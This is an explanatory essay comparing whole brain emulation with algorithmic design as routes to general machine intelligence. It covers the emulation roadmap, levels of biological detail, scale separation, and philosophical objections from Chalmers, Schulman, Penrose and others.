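# Whole brain emulation and algorithmic design as routes to machine intelligence

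## What is the difference between copying a brain, modelling its functions and designing algorithms?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for modelling an entire brain in software, closely enough that the model behaves as the brain would. Algorithmic design is the more familiar way to build an intelligent machine. People write or train software by whatever methods work, whether or not the result resembles a brain. Either approach could in principle lead to general intelligence, the capacity to learn and carry out the broad range of mental tasks that people manage. Some approaches fall between the two. They take something from the brain, such as the function of one part or the way the brain learns, and leave out the rest. Writers usually call this functional modelling, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

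*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the standard reference on emulation, is a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It describes a procedure that starts from one particular brain. Researchers scan the brain very finely, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a large enough computer, where it should act much as the original did. How finely they would have to scan is an open question, so *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) bases its forecast on resolutions drawn at random from a range of guesses. Emulation also assumes that a finite number of features and processes in the brain suffice to describe all of human behaviour, as the physicist Adrian Kent notes in *Replication Ethics* (2019). That assumption seems fairly safe, but it is not certain. For brains the size of a mouse's or a human's, the work remains at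 the proof-of-concept stage, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

### Some neuroscience

Brains do much of their signalling through neurons, cells that gather electrical input from other cells along branching fibres. When the input to a typical neuron passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels to the neuron's synapses, the junctions where the neuron passes signals to other neurons, usually by releasing a chemical. A connectome is the complete map of which neurons connect to which. The map doesn't stay accurate for long, because synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with use. A brain learns through these changes, which are called plasticity. A connectome therefore records the wiring at one point in time. It doesn't include the rules by which the wiring changes or directly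 show how strongly one neuron drives another.

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. It comes from a 2009 count of four male brains, and Goriely calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that a sample of four only supports an average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other whole-brain count he found used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and supports an average of 61 to 73 billion, so the two ranges meet only at about 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made the later count, defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

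Synapse counts are even less certain. A common round figure is 100 trillion, found for instance in Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) assumed 100 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, which gives 500 trillion. Some of the gap may come from double counting. Every synapse joins two neurons, so a count per neuron can include it twice, and *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product for that reason. With 86 billion neurons and 5,000 synapses each, halving gives about 215 trillion. A range of 100 to 500 trillion is reasonable to use. This uncertainty matters little for choosing between the routes, because estimates of how much computing a brain needs differ by factors of a thousand or more.

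### Four ways to build a retina

A convenient example is the retina, the thin sheet of tissue at the back of the eye that turns light into nerve signals. Light-sensitive cells respond to the image, a few layers of other neurons compare neighbouring points in it, and the last layer sends the result to the brain as spikes along the optic nerve.

To emulate a retina, researchers would scan a real one, identify its cells and synapses, estimate how each behaves, and write a program with a counterpart for every one of them. Sandberg and Bostrom list the retina among the systems that could serve as an early "partial emulation", and they require that the data come from a scanned piece of tissue rather than from general knowledge of the species. If the emulation worked, it would respond to an image with the same spikes as the retina. The researchers could build it without programming in a definition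 of an edge, or even knowing that retinas help to find edges.

This last point is a large part of emulation's appeal. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, researchers emulating a brain need a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, and could get both without understanding how the parts produce intelligence. They acknowledge that researchers would still need some understanding of function to know which data matter, and some more to tell whether the model is working.

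Functional modelling of the retina, by contrast, starts with its output. The builder finds out what signals the retina sends for a given pattern of light, then writes a program that produces the same signals with as little computing power as possible. A small piece of image-filtering code might replace a great many cells, with no part of the code representing any particular cell. The model succeeds if the rest of the brain could work as before when receiving its signals. The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned similarly when he used the retina to estimate the computing power of the whole brain.

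A builder can also borrow principles from the brain without copying its cells or signals. One might be a starting layout, such as sheets of units that each receive input from only a small patch of the image. Another might be a learning rule. The best-known candidate is Hebb's rule, under which a connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. The builder then feeds the network images from a camera and lets it organise itself. The visual cortex is a better example for this approach than the retina, because much of the retina's wiring forms before the eyes have seen anything. The network's eventual computations might not match those of any animal's visual system.

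A builder who isn't trying to imitate the brain only has to consider what the machine is for. To steer a robot around furniture, edge-finding software may be enough, or a laser rangefinder may do the job without using images. Bostrom's example of design at its most hand-made was CYC, a huge store of facts and rules of thumb that a team had typed in over more than a decade. Most AI since then has instead learned from data through artificial neural networks, whose units are loosely modelled on neurons. The standard method of training them, backpropagation, works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Bostrom was already describing this method as biologically unrealistic in 1997. Whether to class such networks as borrowing principles from the brain or as free design is a matter of taste.

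The approaches along this range require different kinds of information, so they don't run from hard to easy. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that a very fine-grained model requires enormous quantities of simple information, such as where things are and what type they are, while a coarse one requires a smaller amount of very complex information. A builder who skips the scanning must instead understand what the tissue does or use a learning procedure good enough to replace that understanding.

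### Simulation and emulation

Neuroscientists often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, so a headline about a simulated brain could refer to nearly anything in the range above. The roadmap distinguishes the two terms. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by reproducing the other machine's low-level operations. For example, a laptop that plays games written for an old console reproduces what the console's processor and memory do with the stored information, but not the voltages in the old circuits. An emulation therefore always reproduces a system at some level of description, and how low that level must be for a brain is a separate question.

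Sandberg and Bostrom give the distinction a formal version. Suppose a system has an internal state *x*, receives inputs *I* and produces outputs *O*. One rule, *f*, takes it from each state to the next, and another, *g*, turns its state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state *X* and its own two rules, *F* and *G*. The model simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation therefore has to go through the same internal steps as the system, rather than produce the right outputs through a clever choice of *G*.

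The image filter is a simulation of the retina, and the cell-by-cell model is at least a candidate emulation. The two might be impossible to tell apart on ordinary pictures, but they differ in what an experimenter can disrupt. When one type of cell is silenced in a living retina, the retina's output goes wrong in a particular way. A good emulation should go wrong in the same way when that cell type is silenced in the model, but the filter has no such cells to silence.

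Taken strictly, the definition is probably too demanding for any brain. Networks of as few as three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original could just as easily have done. This standard seems right, because a person's brain would not repeat itself exactly either if someone could return it to an earlier state.

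Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and put it more plainly, saying that an emulation behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there isn't one. They argue that a diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it's hard to see how a few notebooks could determine the state of trillions of synapses.

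In practice, the difference between simulating and emulating a brain is a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues place models on a scale from pure simulation to full emulation along seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, and plasticity. They also set a minimum for a model to count as an emulation. A model can meet this minimum and still match the animal poorly, because faithfulness is measured separately. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 percent of the original brain's neurons.

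### Two things called functional modelling

Bostrom's 1997 paper uses functional modelling in both senses. In the section on hardware, he considers replacing whole modules of about 1,000 neurons with something that does the same job with less computation. In the section on software, he proposes to find out which few learning rules the brain uses and roughly how a newborn's brain is laid out, then build a network based on them and give it cameras, microphones and robot limbs to learn with. He says the result need not model the brain in any biologically realistic way.

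Anyone who wants to replace parts has to know what each part does in the working brain, including how its behaviour changes as the brain learns. The natural evidence of that knowledge is a substitute that works. Bostrom notes that if builders can design the more efficient module only after studying a complete working brain model, the saving comes too late to help anyone reach human-level intelligence for the first time.

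Borrowing principles requires less anatomical detail, but it depends on the brain's abilities coming mostly from general-purpose learning rather than from a separate, intricate inborn circuit for each ability. Bostrom cites an experiment on newborn ferrets in which researchers rerouted visual input to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and that region became sensitive to visual features. This is evidence that cortex is flexible, but it has almost no bearing on whether a program could replace 1,000 particular neurons. Nor would a program that mimicked those neurons perfectly explain the brain's learning rules. People who argue that "modelling the brain's functions" is feasible can easily confuse borrowing principles with replacing neurons, and they tend to count evidence for either as evidence for both.

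### What counts as success

A builder might want general intelligence, a human-like mind that is no particular person, or a copy of one person, and discussions of emulation often conflate these goals. The roadmap's success criteria cover the last two. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of human beings. An "individual" emulation also keeps most of the memories and skills of the scanned brain, and resembles that brain more than any other. For an animal, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that people who knew it should be able to recognise its emulation.

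General intelligence is a different goal from copying a person, and it is the one that matters for comparing routes to machine intelligence. A machine could learn new trades and do original science without human moods or memories of a childhood. The diary model's invented memory would disqualify it as a copy of the diary's author, but would be a fairly minor flaw in a general problem-solver. Conversely, a brain model could meet one of the roadmap's lower criteria for success by producing a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as deep sleep, without being able to solve any problems.

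So it matters which goal an objection applies to. If scanning always destroyed the fine detail that stores memories, copying a person would be hopeless, but it might still be possible to create a generic human-like mind that had to learn everything afresh. A working emulation of either kind would presumably be generally intelligent, because the people it was modelled on are, but a generally intelligent machine need not be an emulation. Whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original are separate questions, as Kent points out, and a machine's ability to do intellectual work doesn't depend on the answers.

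Superintelligence is a more demanding standard than any of these. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people at nearly everything, from original science to dealing with others and showing good sense. An intellect can meet this definition whatever it is made of and whether or not it has experiences. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify, although they can do things that no individual can, because they are not single intellects. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Bostrom also distinguishes weak superintelligence, which has roughly human abilities but runs much faster, from strong superintelligence, which is qualitatively better. An emulated person on a fast enough computer would already be weakly superintelligent, but reaching the strong form would require improving the design of the mind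 itself.

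## Why would a machine that reproduces the brain's functions be generally intelligent?

The usual argument starts from the one uncontroversial case of general intelligence, the human brain. If the brain's abilities come from what its parts do with signals, a machine whose parts did the same things should have the same abilities, whatever its builders made it from. Written out, the argument runs:

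1. The brain's intelligence comes from what its parts compute, meaning how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how it changes in the process.
2. Something other than living tissue, such as a computer, can carry out those computations.
3. People can find out what the computations are.
4. So people could build a machine that performs them, and it would be intelligent.

People who want to emulate a brain have to find out how each kind of cell or synapse responds to its inputs, while those who want to borrow its principles have to find out only its learning rules and starting layout.

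### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave a more careful version:

- (i) The human brain is a machine.
- (ii) Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
- (iii) If they emulate it, there will be AI.
- (iv) So there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.

He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

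Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. A liver is a machine in this sense, although nobody thinks livers work by computing. Premise (i) is therefore weaker than the claim that intelligence comes from computation, and someone who thinks the brain does something other than compute can still accept it.

His argument that a computer could emulate the brain rests partly on physics. If a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes to any desired accuracy, it can emulate any machine by simulating everything inside it. Nobody would need to know which of the brain's processes matter, because the simulation would include all of them. But this only shows that emulation is possible in principle. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), thinks that copying a brain molecule for molecule would be unfeasible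 even in the medium-to-far term, and possibly too much for any computer.

Chalmers also appeals to the general progress of science, and his long timeframe helps this argument. He answers Arkady Plotnitsky's objection that the brain may be too complex to emulate in a reply to 26 commentaries on his paper; the reply is also titled *The Singularity*. Chalmers thinks it more than likely that by 2100 people will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allows a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these are rough estimates based on intuition.

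An emulation would count as AI almost by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. He does this to set aside objections like John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following English instructions for handling the symbols. His answers might convince the people outside, though he understands none of them. In *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, an essay otherwise quite hostile to the ambitions of AI, Schulman (2009) points out that one program that only appears to understand doesn't show that no program could understand. Chalmers doesn't need to settle the matter, because a machine that produced original science would change the world just as much if it understood nothing.

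### Replacing the brain one part at a time

In practice, builders would want to work with units larger than molecules, usually neurons. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a thought experiment, which Schulman quotes, in which chips gradually replace the cells of someone's brain, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. Pylyshyn says that anyone who thinks this wouldn't be enough to preserve a mind must accept that the person would go on talking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it, which he finds astonishing.

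The claim that the person would go on talking has a simple justification. Divide time into small steps. What a part sends out at the next step depends on the signals it has received so far, and those signals come either from other parts or from the senses. Now suppose that each chip would respond to any history of inputs as the original cell would have. If every part has sent the right signals up to now, then every part has also received the right signals, so every part will send the right signals at the next step. The same reasoning applies at the step after that, and so on. The muscles of the mouth and throat therefore receive the signals they would have received anyway, and the person says the same words. (If the cells behave partly at random, the chips have to match their probabilities, and the speech will then be as likely as before rather than identical.)

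This reasoning works for parts of any size, including synapses and whole brain regions, but it depends on two demanding conditions. One is that the match must hold for every possible history of inputs, and no experimenter could check them all. If a neuron has 5,000 synapses, each either active or silent in a given millisecond, it has 2^5000 possible input patterns in that millisecond, a number with about 1,500 digits. Schulman notes that a neuron, unlike a computer component, has no designer's specification to look up. Researchers can only observe some of its responses and infer the rest. Knowing the mechanism helps a good deal with that inference but doesn't make it certain.

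The other condition is that "inputs and outputs" include everything that passes between the parts, and neurons communicate by more than spikes. Mandelbaum emphasises neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole populations of neurons respond. Neuromodulators can switch a whole circuit on or off or change its rhythm. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, they act on every neuron and synapse. A chip that reproduced only a cell's electrical behaviour could not respond to these signals or grow new connections. These problems don't refute the replacement step, but they add to what a replacement must reproduce.

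Schulman fears that if a neuron is more than its input-output function, Pylyshyn's procedure would kill the brain cell by cell. But if the chips match the neurons' input-output functions, nobody could observe this death, because the person's behaviour would never change. A visible decline would mean that some chips had failed to match. So as an objection to machine intelligence, rather than to machine consciousness, his worry is about whether anyone could build accurate enough chips.

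### Small errors

No replacement would be perfect. Schulman asks whether a duplicate processor would be good enough if it performed 95 percent or 99.9 percent of its operations correctly, given that programs contain billions of instructions. Such a processor would clearly not be good enough, because a single error can crash a program, and even at 99.9 percent accuracy a chain of 1,000 operations would be free of errors only about 37 percent of the time.

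A brain that works despite random disturbances of a certain size should also tolerate modelling errors that resemble those disturbances. In a blog post for The New Atlantis, Schulman grants that small errors might disappear as noise at higher levels, but he thinks they might equally grow into wild differences in behaviour. He adds that nobody knows which details a model can safely omit. A physicist commenting on the post replied that neurons are too noisy for exact biological accuracy to matter. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, that a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, relies on the same reasoning.

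It also matters whether the errors in the replacement neurons are independent of one another, not just how large they are. Suppose that 10,000 neurons jointly represent the brightness of a patch of light. If each replacement is slightly wrong in its own random way, averaging over the group makes the typical error about 100 times smaller. But if all the replacements share one slightly mistaken cell model, they are all wrong in the same direction, and averaging doesn't help. A shared error too small to notice in any single neuron, such as firing a little too readily, might then push a large network into something like a seizure. A slight bias in a learning rule could also build up over years of simulated life. Real brains have ways of correcting drift, and a model that included them might cope, but those mechanisms would also have to be reproduced accurately.

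The noise standard still seems right, provided that researchers apply it to large groups of cells over long periods as well as to individual cells. It is also easier to meet when the goal is general intelligence rather than a copy of a particular person.

### Bostrom's case for borrowing principles

A builder who borrows the brain's principles can avoid matching its cells. Bostrom's plan for doing this needs learning rules, an initial architecture and sensory input. Existing equipment could supply the input, so the plan depends on whether people can discover the rules and the architecture.

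He guessed in 1997 that the brain has very few learning rules, "maybe as few as two or three". Hebb's rule was his leading candidate, but he didn't think it was enough, because nobody had explained how it alone could produce every kind of human learning, such as storing structured information in long-term memory. He expected that it would at least need to be combined with learning from reward.

The initial architecture worried him more. A newborn's brain already has structure, and neuroscientists couldn't say exactly what that structure was or how much of it a builder would have to preserve. His approach would be unexpectedly hard if each mental ability needed its own intricate inborn circuit.

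Most of Bostrom's evidence against this possibility concerns the flexibility of the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain that does much of its high-level processing. Besides the experiment on ferrets with rerouted visual input, he cites a 1997 study in which Cohen and colleagues found that people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to process touch when they read Braille. If a child's cortex is damaged early enough, other areas can often take over the lost functions, even when the damage is sizeable. Bostrom adds that cortical circuitry looks remarkably similar across regions and even across species. He also argues that the human line drew ahead of other apes over a relatively brief period, which left evolution too little time to build much specific knowledge into the parts of the cortex that made the difference.

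He acknowledges exceptions. People who lose the hippocampus, an older structure, can't learn new facts or remember new events, and no other region takes over. Whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than humans but lack our capacity for abstract thought, so a large cortex isn't enough to produce it. He suggests that a fairly simple difference could explain this, such as an inborn human drive to learn about abstract relationships.

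The ferret and Braille findings are good evidence that a cortical region's input strongly influences what the region does. They are weaker evidence that the machinery is simple. A circuit that appears all over the cortex could still be intricate, and that intricacy could be what allows it to learn so well. Similarly, the argument from evolutionary time suggests that an ape's brain is most of the way to a human one, which is encouraging only if an ape's brain is easy to build.

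### How much is innate?

Some animal behaviour leaves hardly any room for learning. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of newly hatched turtles heading out to sea and mice responding to looming shapes. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is like this, encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning algorithms. Animals are born with highly structured wiring, which allows them to learn quickly afterwards. Artificial networks start without this structure, so they need enormous numbers of labelled examples.

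A genome is far too small to list a brain's connections. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which can hold about six billion bits. Naming one target among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a list of 100 trillion synapses would need some 3.6 quadrillion bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador concludes that the wiring must pass through a "genomic bottleneck", meaning that the genome contains compressed rules from which the developing brain produces the connections. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Zador's group, studies the problem quantitatively in artificial networks. It too begins with animals that have complex abilities soon after birth, such as spiders that spin webs.

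Zador's argument counts against the hope that a good learning rule and a stream of video would be enough to produce general intelligence. It conflicts less sharply with Bostrom, who also asks for an initial architecture and whose evidence comes from the neocortex, which spiders don't have. The two disagree about how much the architecture has to contain, and the genomic bottleneck gives each side some support. It implies that much of the brain's ability comes from inborn structure, but it also limits how complicated the instructions for that structure can be. The genome's six billion bits amount to less than a gigabyte, and most of the genome has nothing to do with wiring brains. Short instructions can still be very hard to discover. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce these, and they work only inside a growing embryo whose cells can carry them out.

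Whole brain emulation could reproduce innate abilities as well as learned ones, because a scan of an adult brain would record both inborn and learned connections. The researchers wouldn't need to know which were which.

### Hanson's contrast

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares emulation with ordinary AI, by which he means every other approach to writing smart software. He observes that both require people to understand something well enough to build a working substitute for it. Ordinary AI needs a substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does, whereas emulation needs one only for what brain cells do for brains, which is to take in signals, change their internal states and send signals out. Most of a cell's complexity serves other purposes, such as reproducing and fighting off invaders, and an emulation can omit it.

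Emulation also requires scans and fast computers, but Hanson argues that the simpler an adequate cell model is, the less detail researchers have to scan and the less computing they need. So the relative difficulty of the two routes depends mainly on whether cells or brains are easier to model.

Hanson thinks brain emulation is likely to come before ordinary AI. In the parts of the brain that people have emulated, such as the early stages of sight and hearing, the cells seem to perform fairly simple functions, as do most cells in other organs. A whole brain, however, performs a very wide range of tasks. To expect ordinary AI first, he argues, one must believe both that intelligence can have a far simpler design than the one that evolved and that the evolved design depends on cells that nobody can simplify much. He finds this combination unlikely because natural selection strongly favored versions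 of the design that needed fewer resources.

One commenter, who had worked in a lab that simulated neural networks, disagreed. In that lab, a network of simplified neurons with a Hebbian learning rule had seemed much easier to model than the chemistry of real neurons. This doesn't fully answer Hanson's point, since he isn't asking for a complete model of the cell, and a network of simple units can replace a brain only if it can do what a brain does.

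A more serious problem is that Hanson measures difficulty by how complex the finished substitute must be. With machine learning, people can build a complex system without having to understand its complexity. A training program that fits on a few pages can produce a network with billions of adjusted connections that nobody designed or could explain. His observation that artificial systems had managed only a small range of human tasks is also badly out of date. Still, the contrast is useful because it shows that people pursuing emulation are betting that what brain cells do for the brain is simple enough to model.

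### Could the brain rely on physics that no computer can simulate?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have both denied that a computer can do what the brain does. Both start from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so can't be a machine following those rules. Critics usually reply that the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody is in a position to know this about all the rules behind their own thinking. Penrose went further and proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

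Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, but says they wouldn't rule out machine intelligence even if they succeeded. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system. If the brain uses some exotic physical process, engineers could presumably build a device that uses it too.

This reply saves the conclusion, but Chalmers supported the capacity to emulate brains by claiming that a computer can simulate any physical process as closely as desired, and that claim is false if Penrose is right. Emulation would then mean building special hardware rather than writing software. Schulman comments that this would be an entirely different project from the original project of running a mind on a digital computer, and that earlier work on programming minds would be irrelevant to it.

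The logician Selmer Bringsjord developed the objection into a supposed proof that ordinary computers can never lead to superintelligence, because a system limited to computable processes can't create one that goes beyond them. Chalmers answers that the range of intelligence from mice to Einstein may well fall within what is computable, so machines could become much more intelligent than us using only computable processes. An AI that could manipulate physical objects might also build a device that uses non-computable processes, if any exist in nature.

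Penrose is right only if physics contains a process that computers can't even approximate and neurons use it to think. Bostrom considers it implausible that quantum effects play this role and assumes they don't, which seems reasonable. Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is the view that something non-physical affects the brain's behaviour. He sees little evidence for this view but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

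### A mind without clean layers

Schulman's main objection is more troublesome, because it doesn't depend on unusual physics. Computers have layers, such as the program, the processor's instructions and the transistors, and engineers designed each layer so that people can explain what happens in it without referring to the others. For example, an engineer can explain how a processor carries out its instructions without knowing that they belong to a web browser. Nobody designed the brain this way. Scientists divide it into psychology, cells and chemistry to help them understand it, but someone building an emulation may not be able to copy one of these levels and safely ignore those below it. Schulman calls the mind "a tangled hierarchy of organization and causation", in which changes at each level alter the others.

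He sees the history of AI as a retreat to lower levels of description. Early researchers tried to write down the rules of reasoning. Later ones turned to general-purpose learning techniques for narrower tasks, and some have now settled on copying neurons. If neurons turn out not to be the right unit to copy, he expects the retreat to continue, perhaps to elementary particles.

This challenges the premise that intelligence comes from what the brain's parts compute, since there may be no particular set of parts for which that is true. It also challenges the premise that people can discover the computations. Defenders of emulation reply that they can always move down a level. Pylyshyn's answer was "Let Searle name the level, and it can be simulated perfectly well", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a lower level to delay the project by only a decade or two. That seems too optimistic, given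 how quickly the amount of detail grows at lower levels. But Schulman also asks for too much, because a layer can be useful without being perfectly sealed. Even a computer's layers aren't perfectly sealed, since an overheating processor makes mistakes that nobody could predict from the software. Emulation needs scale separation, which means a level below which further detail makes no difference to what the whole brain does, at least within the limits of its noise. Experiments will have to determine whether such a level exists.

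Reporting on one of Chalmers's talks, The New Atlantis raised a related doubt about how people would find the function behind intelligence if they could not work it out from the brain or by direct engineering. Chalmers answers a similar objection by saying that they could first emulate the brain by brute force, then learn how it works by experimenting on the emulation. Schulman accepts that a low-level copy might work, but he thinks its makers would have no idea how to control it, improve it or apply it to anything useful. This is overstated for a faithful copy of a person, because its makers could talk to it, but the worry is fairer for a defective copy. Mandelbaum suggests that an emulation lacking the right neurochemistry might have no desires, and would then be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to operate.

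### Does intelligence need a body?

Some critics reply that the brain is the wrong thing to copy, because intelligence belongs to a whole creature living in a world. Supporters of the embodied mind hold that moving and acting are part of thinking, not just aids to it. Others hold that the mind also includes tools such as a phone. If these critics are right, the brain's parts alone don't account for its intelligence, and an isolated emulation might not think at all.

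Chalmers answers that builders can supply whatever is missing by putting the AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or by simulating the body and its surroundings along with the brain. Mandelbaum, who is sceptical about emulation for other reasons, agrees that embodiment is "not a deep obstacle". Embodiment restricts the environments an emulation can exist in but not what it can run on, and he thinks anyone able to copy an entire brain could also provide some senses, limbs and objects.

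They are probably right, although replacing the body may take more than cameras and robot arms, because the body also acts on the brain chemically. Mandelbaum himself notes that steroids from the adrenal glands and sex organs influence behaviour and don't appear in any wiring diagram. An emulation would need a substitute for these glands, along with cell models that respond to what they release.

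## How much biological detail has to be reproduced?

Nobody could record and simulate every atom in a brain, so every emulation must leave something out. Sandberg and Bostrom sort the options into eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list that John Fiala introduced at their 2007 workshop. From level 4 onwards, each level keeps everything in the one before it and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the model represents | What data it demands |
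|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level information processing, as in early AI programs | An account of what each mental process does |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions as functional units, with the links between them | A map of regions that holds for the whole species, and what each region computes |
| 3. Populations | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | Connections and typical firing rates |
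| 4. Spiking network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses | The connectome, the strength of synapses, and how each type of cell fires |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents within each part of a neuron | Cell shapes, types of ion channel, ion concentrations, effects of neuromodulators |
| 6. Metabolome | Small molecules in each part of a cell | Concentrations of transmitters and products of metabolism |
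| 7. Proteome | Proteins and gene activity | Protein concentrations and levels of gene expression |
| 8. Protein complexes | The ways proteins join together | The state of each kind of complex |
| 9. Location of complexes | The internal layout of cells | Where the complexes sit |
| 10. Single molecules | Random behaviour of individual molecules | Positions of molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Quantum states, which a scan may be unable to capture even in principle |

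Much of the practical debate is about levels 4 and 5. Models at level 4 often use point neurons, which have no internal structure. A common version follows a single voltage *V*, measured from its resting value:

τ dV/dt = −V + R·I

Incoming current *I* raises the voltage *V* in proportion to the resistance *R*, and the time constant τ sets how quickly the effect of old input fades. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *V* resets. An input has the same effect wherever on the cell it arrives.

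Level 5 typically uses multicompartment neurons, which consist of connected segments with their own electrical equations. For segment *i*:

C dVᵢ/dt = Σₖ gₖ(Eₖ − Vᵢ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

Here *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. One sum covers the ion channels, which are pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. Each type of channel *k* pulls the voltage towards its own value *Eₖ*, with a strength *gₖ* that may itself depend on the voltage. The other sum is the current from neighbouring segments. In this model, the combined effect of two inputs can depend on whether they arrive on the same branch or on separate ones.

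### Scale separation

An emulation can leave out detail below a given level only if there is scale separation at that level, meaning that finer detail makes no difference to what the whole system does. In a laser, for example, the light comes from atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field, but physicists can predict the laser's large-scale behaviour without tracking the atoms. Turbulent fluids lack this separation because eddies of very different sizes affect one another, so a model of only the large eddies goes wrong.

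If the brain has scale separation at the synapse, an emulation can replace the synapse's chemistry with a short rule for how it passes on signals and changes strength. If the brain is more like a turbulent fluid, events too small for the model to include will keep changing the real brain's activity in ways the model can't predict. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no suitable level of detail, although models of particular brain processes could still be useful.

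Very small disturbances sometimes affect behaviour. The roadmap cites a 2008 experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed. This is a problem for models that represent only the averages of large groups of neurons. But it provides little evidence about whether the chemistry inside each neuron matters, and it doesn't rule out scale separation at the level of neurons.

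The workshop's participants favoured levels 4 to 6 in an informal poll. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing all the effects of ion channels and internal chemistry would probably take level 6 or finer. The roadmap's acknowledgements list only 13 participants. Their opinions were informed, but they had no measurement of where scale separation occurs. For his 2014 forecast, Sandberg drew resolutions at random from a range centred on the poll, so the forecast isn't independent support for the poll's result.

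To find out how much detail is needed, researchers would have to model the same small piece of nervous system at several levels of detail and see which models behave correctly. Success with a retina might not carry over to the cortex, since the level below which detail stops mattering could differ between tissues. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the question was still unresolved, with experts disagreeing about whether modeling neurons is enough or individual molecules matter.

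### Imitating a single neuron

Some of the best evidence about levels 4 and 5 comes from artificial networks trained to imitate one cell. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, began with a multicompartment model of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed the model varied input patterns, recorded when it fired, and trained networks to predict from the recent inputs whether it would fire in each millisecond.

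The method had already worked on a point neuron, which a network with a single hidden unit (one between the input and the output) could imitate almost perfectly. The pyramidal neuron was far harder. An extensive search of ordinary networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, found none that fitted well. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at successive moments, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels. Given one millisecond in which the neuron fired and one in which it didn't, this network assigned a higher probability of firing to the first about 99 percent of the time.

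That figure is less impressive than it sounds because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second, an imitation that wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2 percent of the silent milliseconds will produce about two false spikes for every real one. Some of these would be real spikes predicted slightly early or late, but the behavior of a large network of such imitations might still gradually diverge from that of the original.

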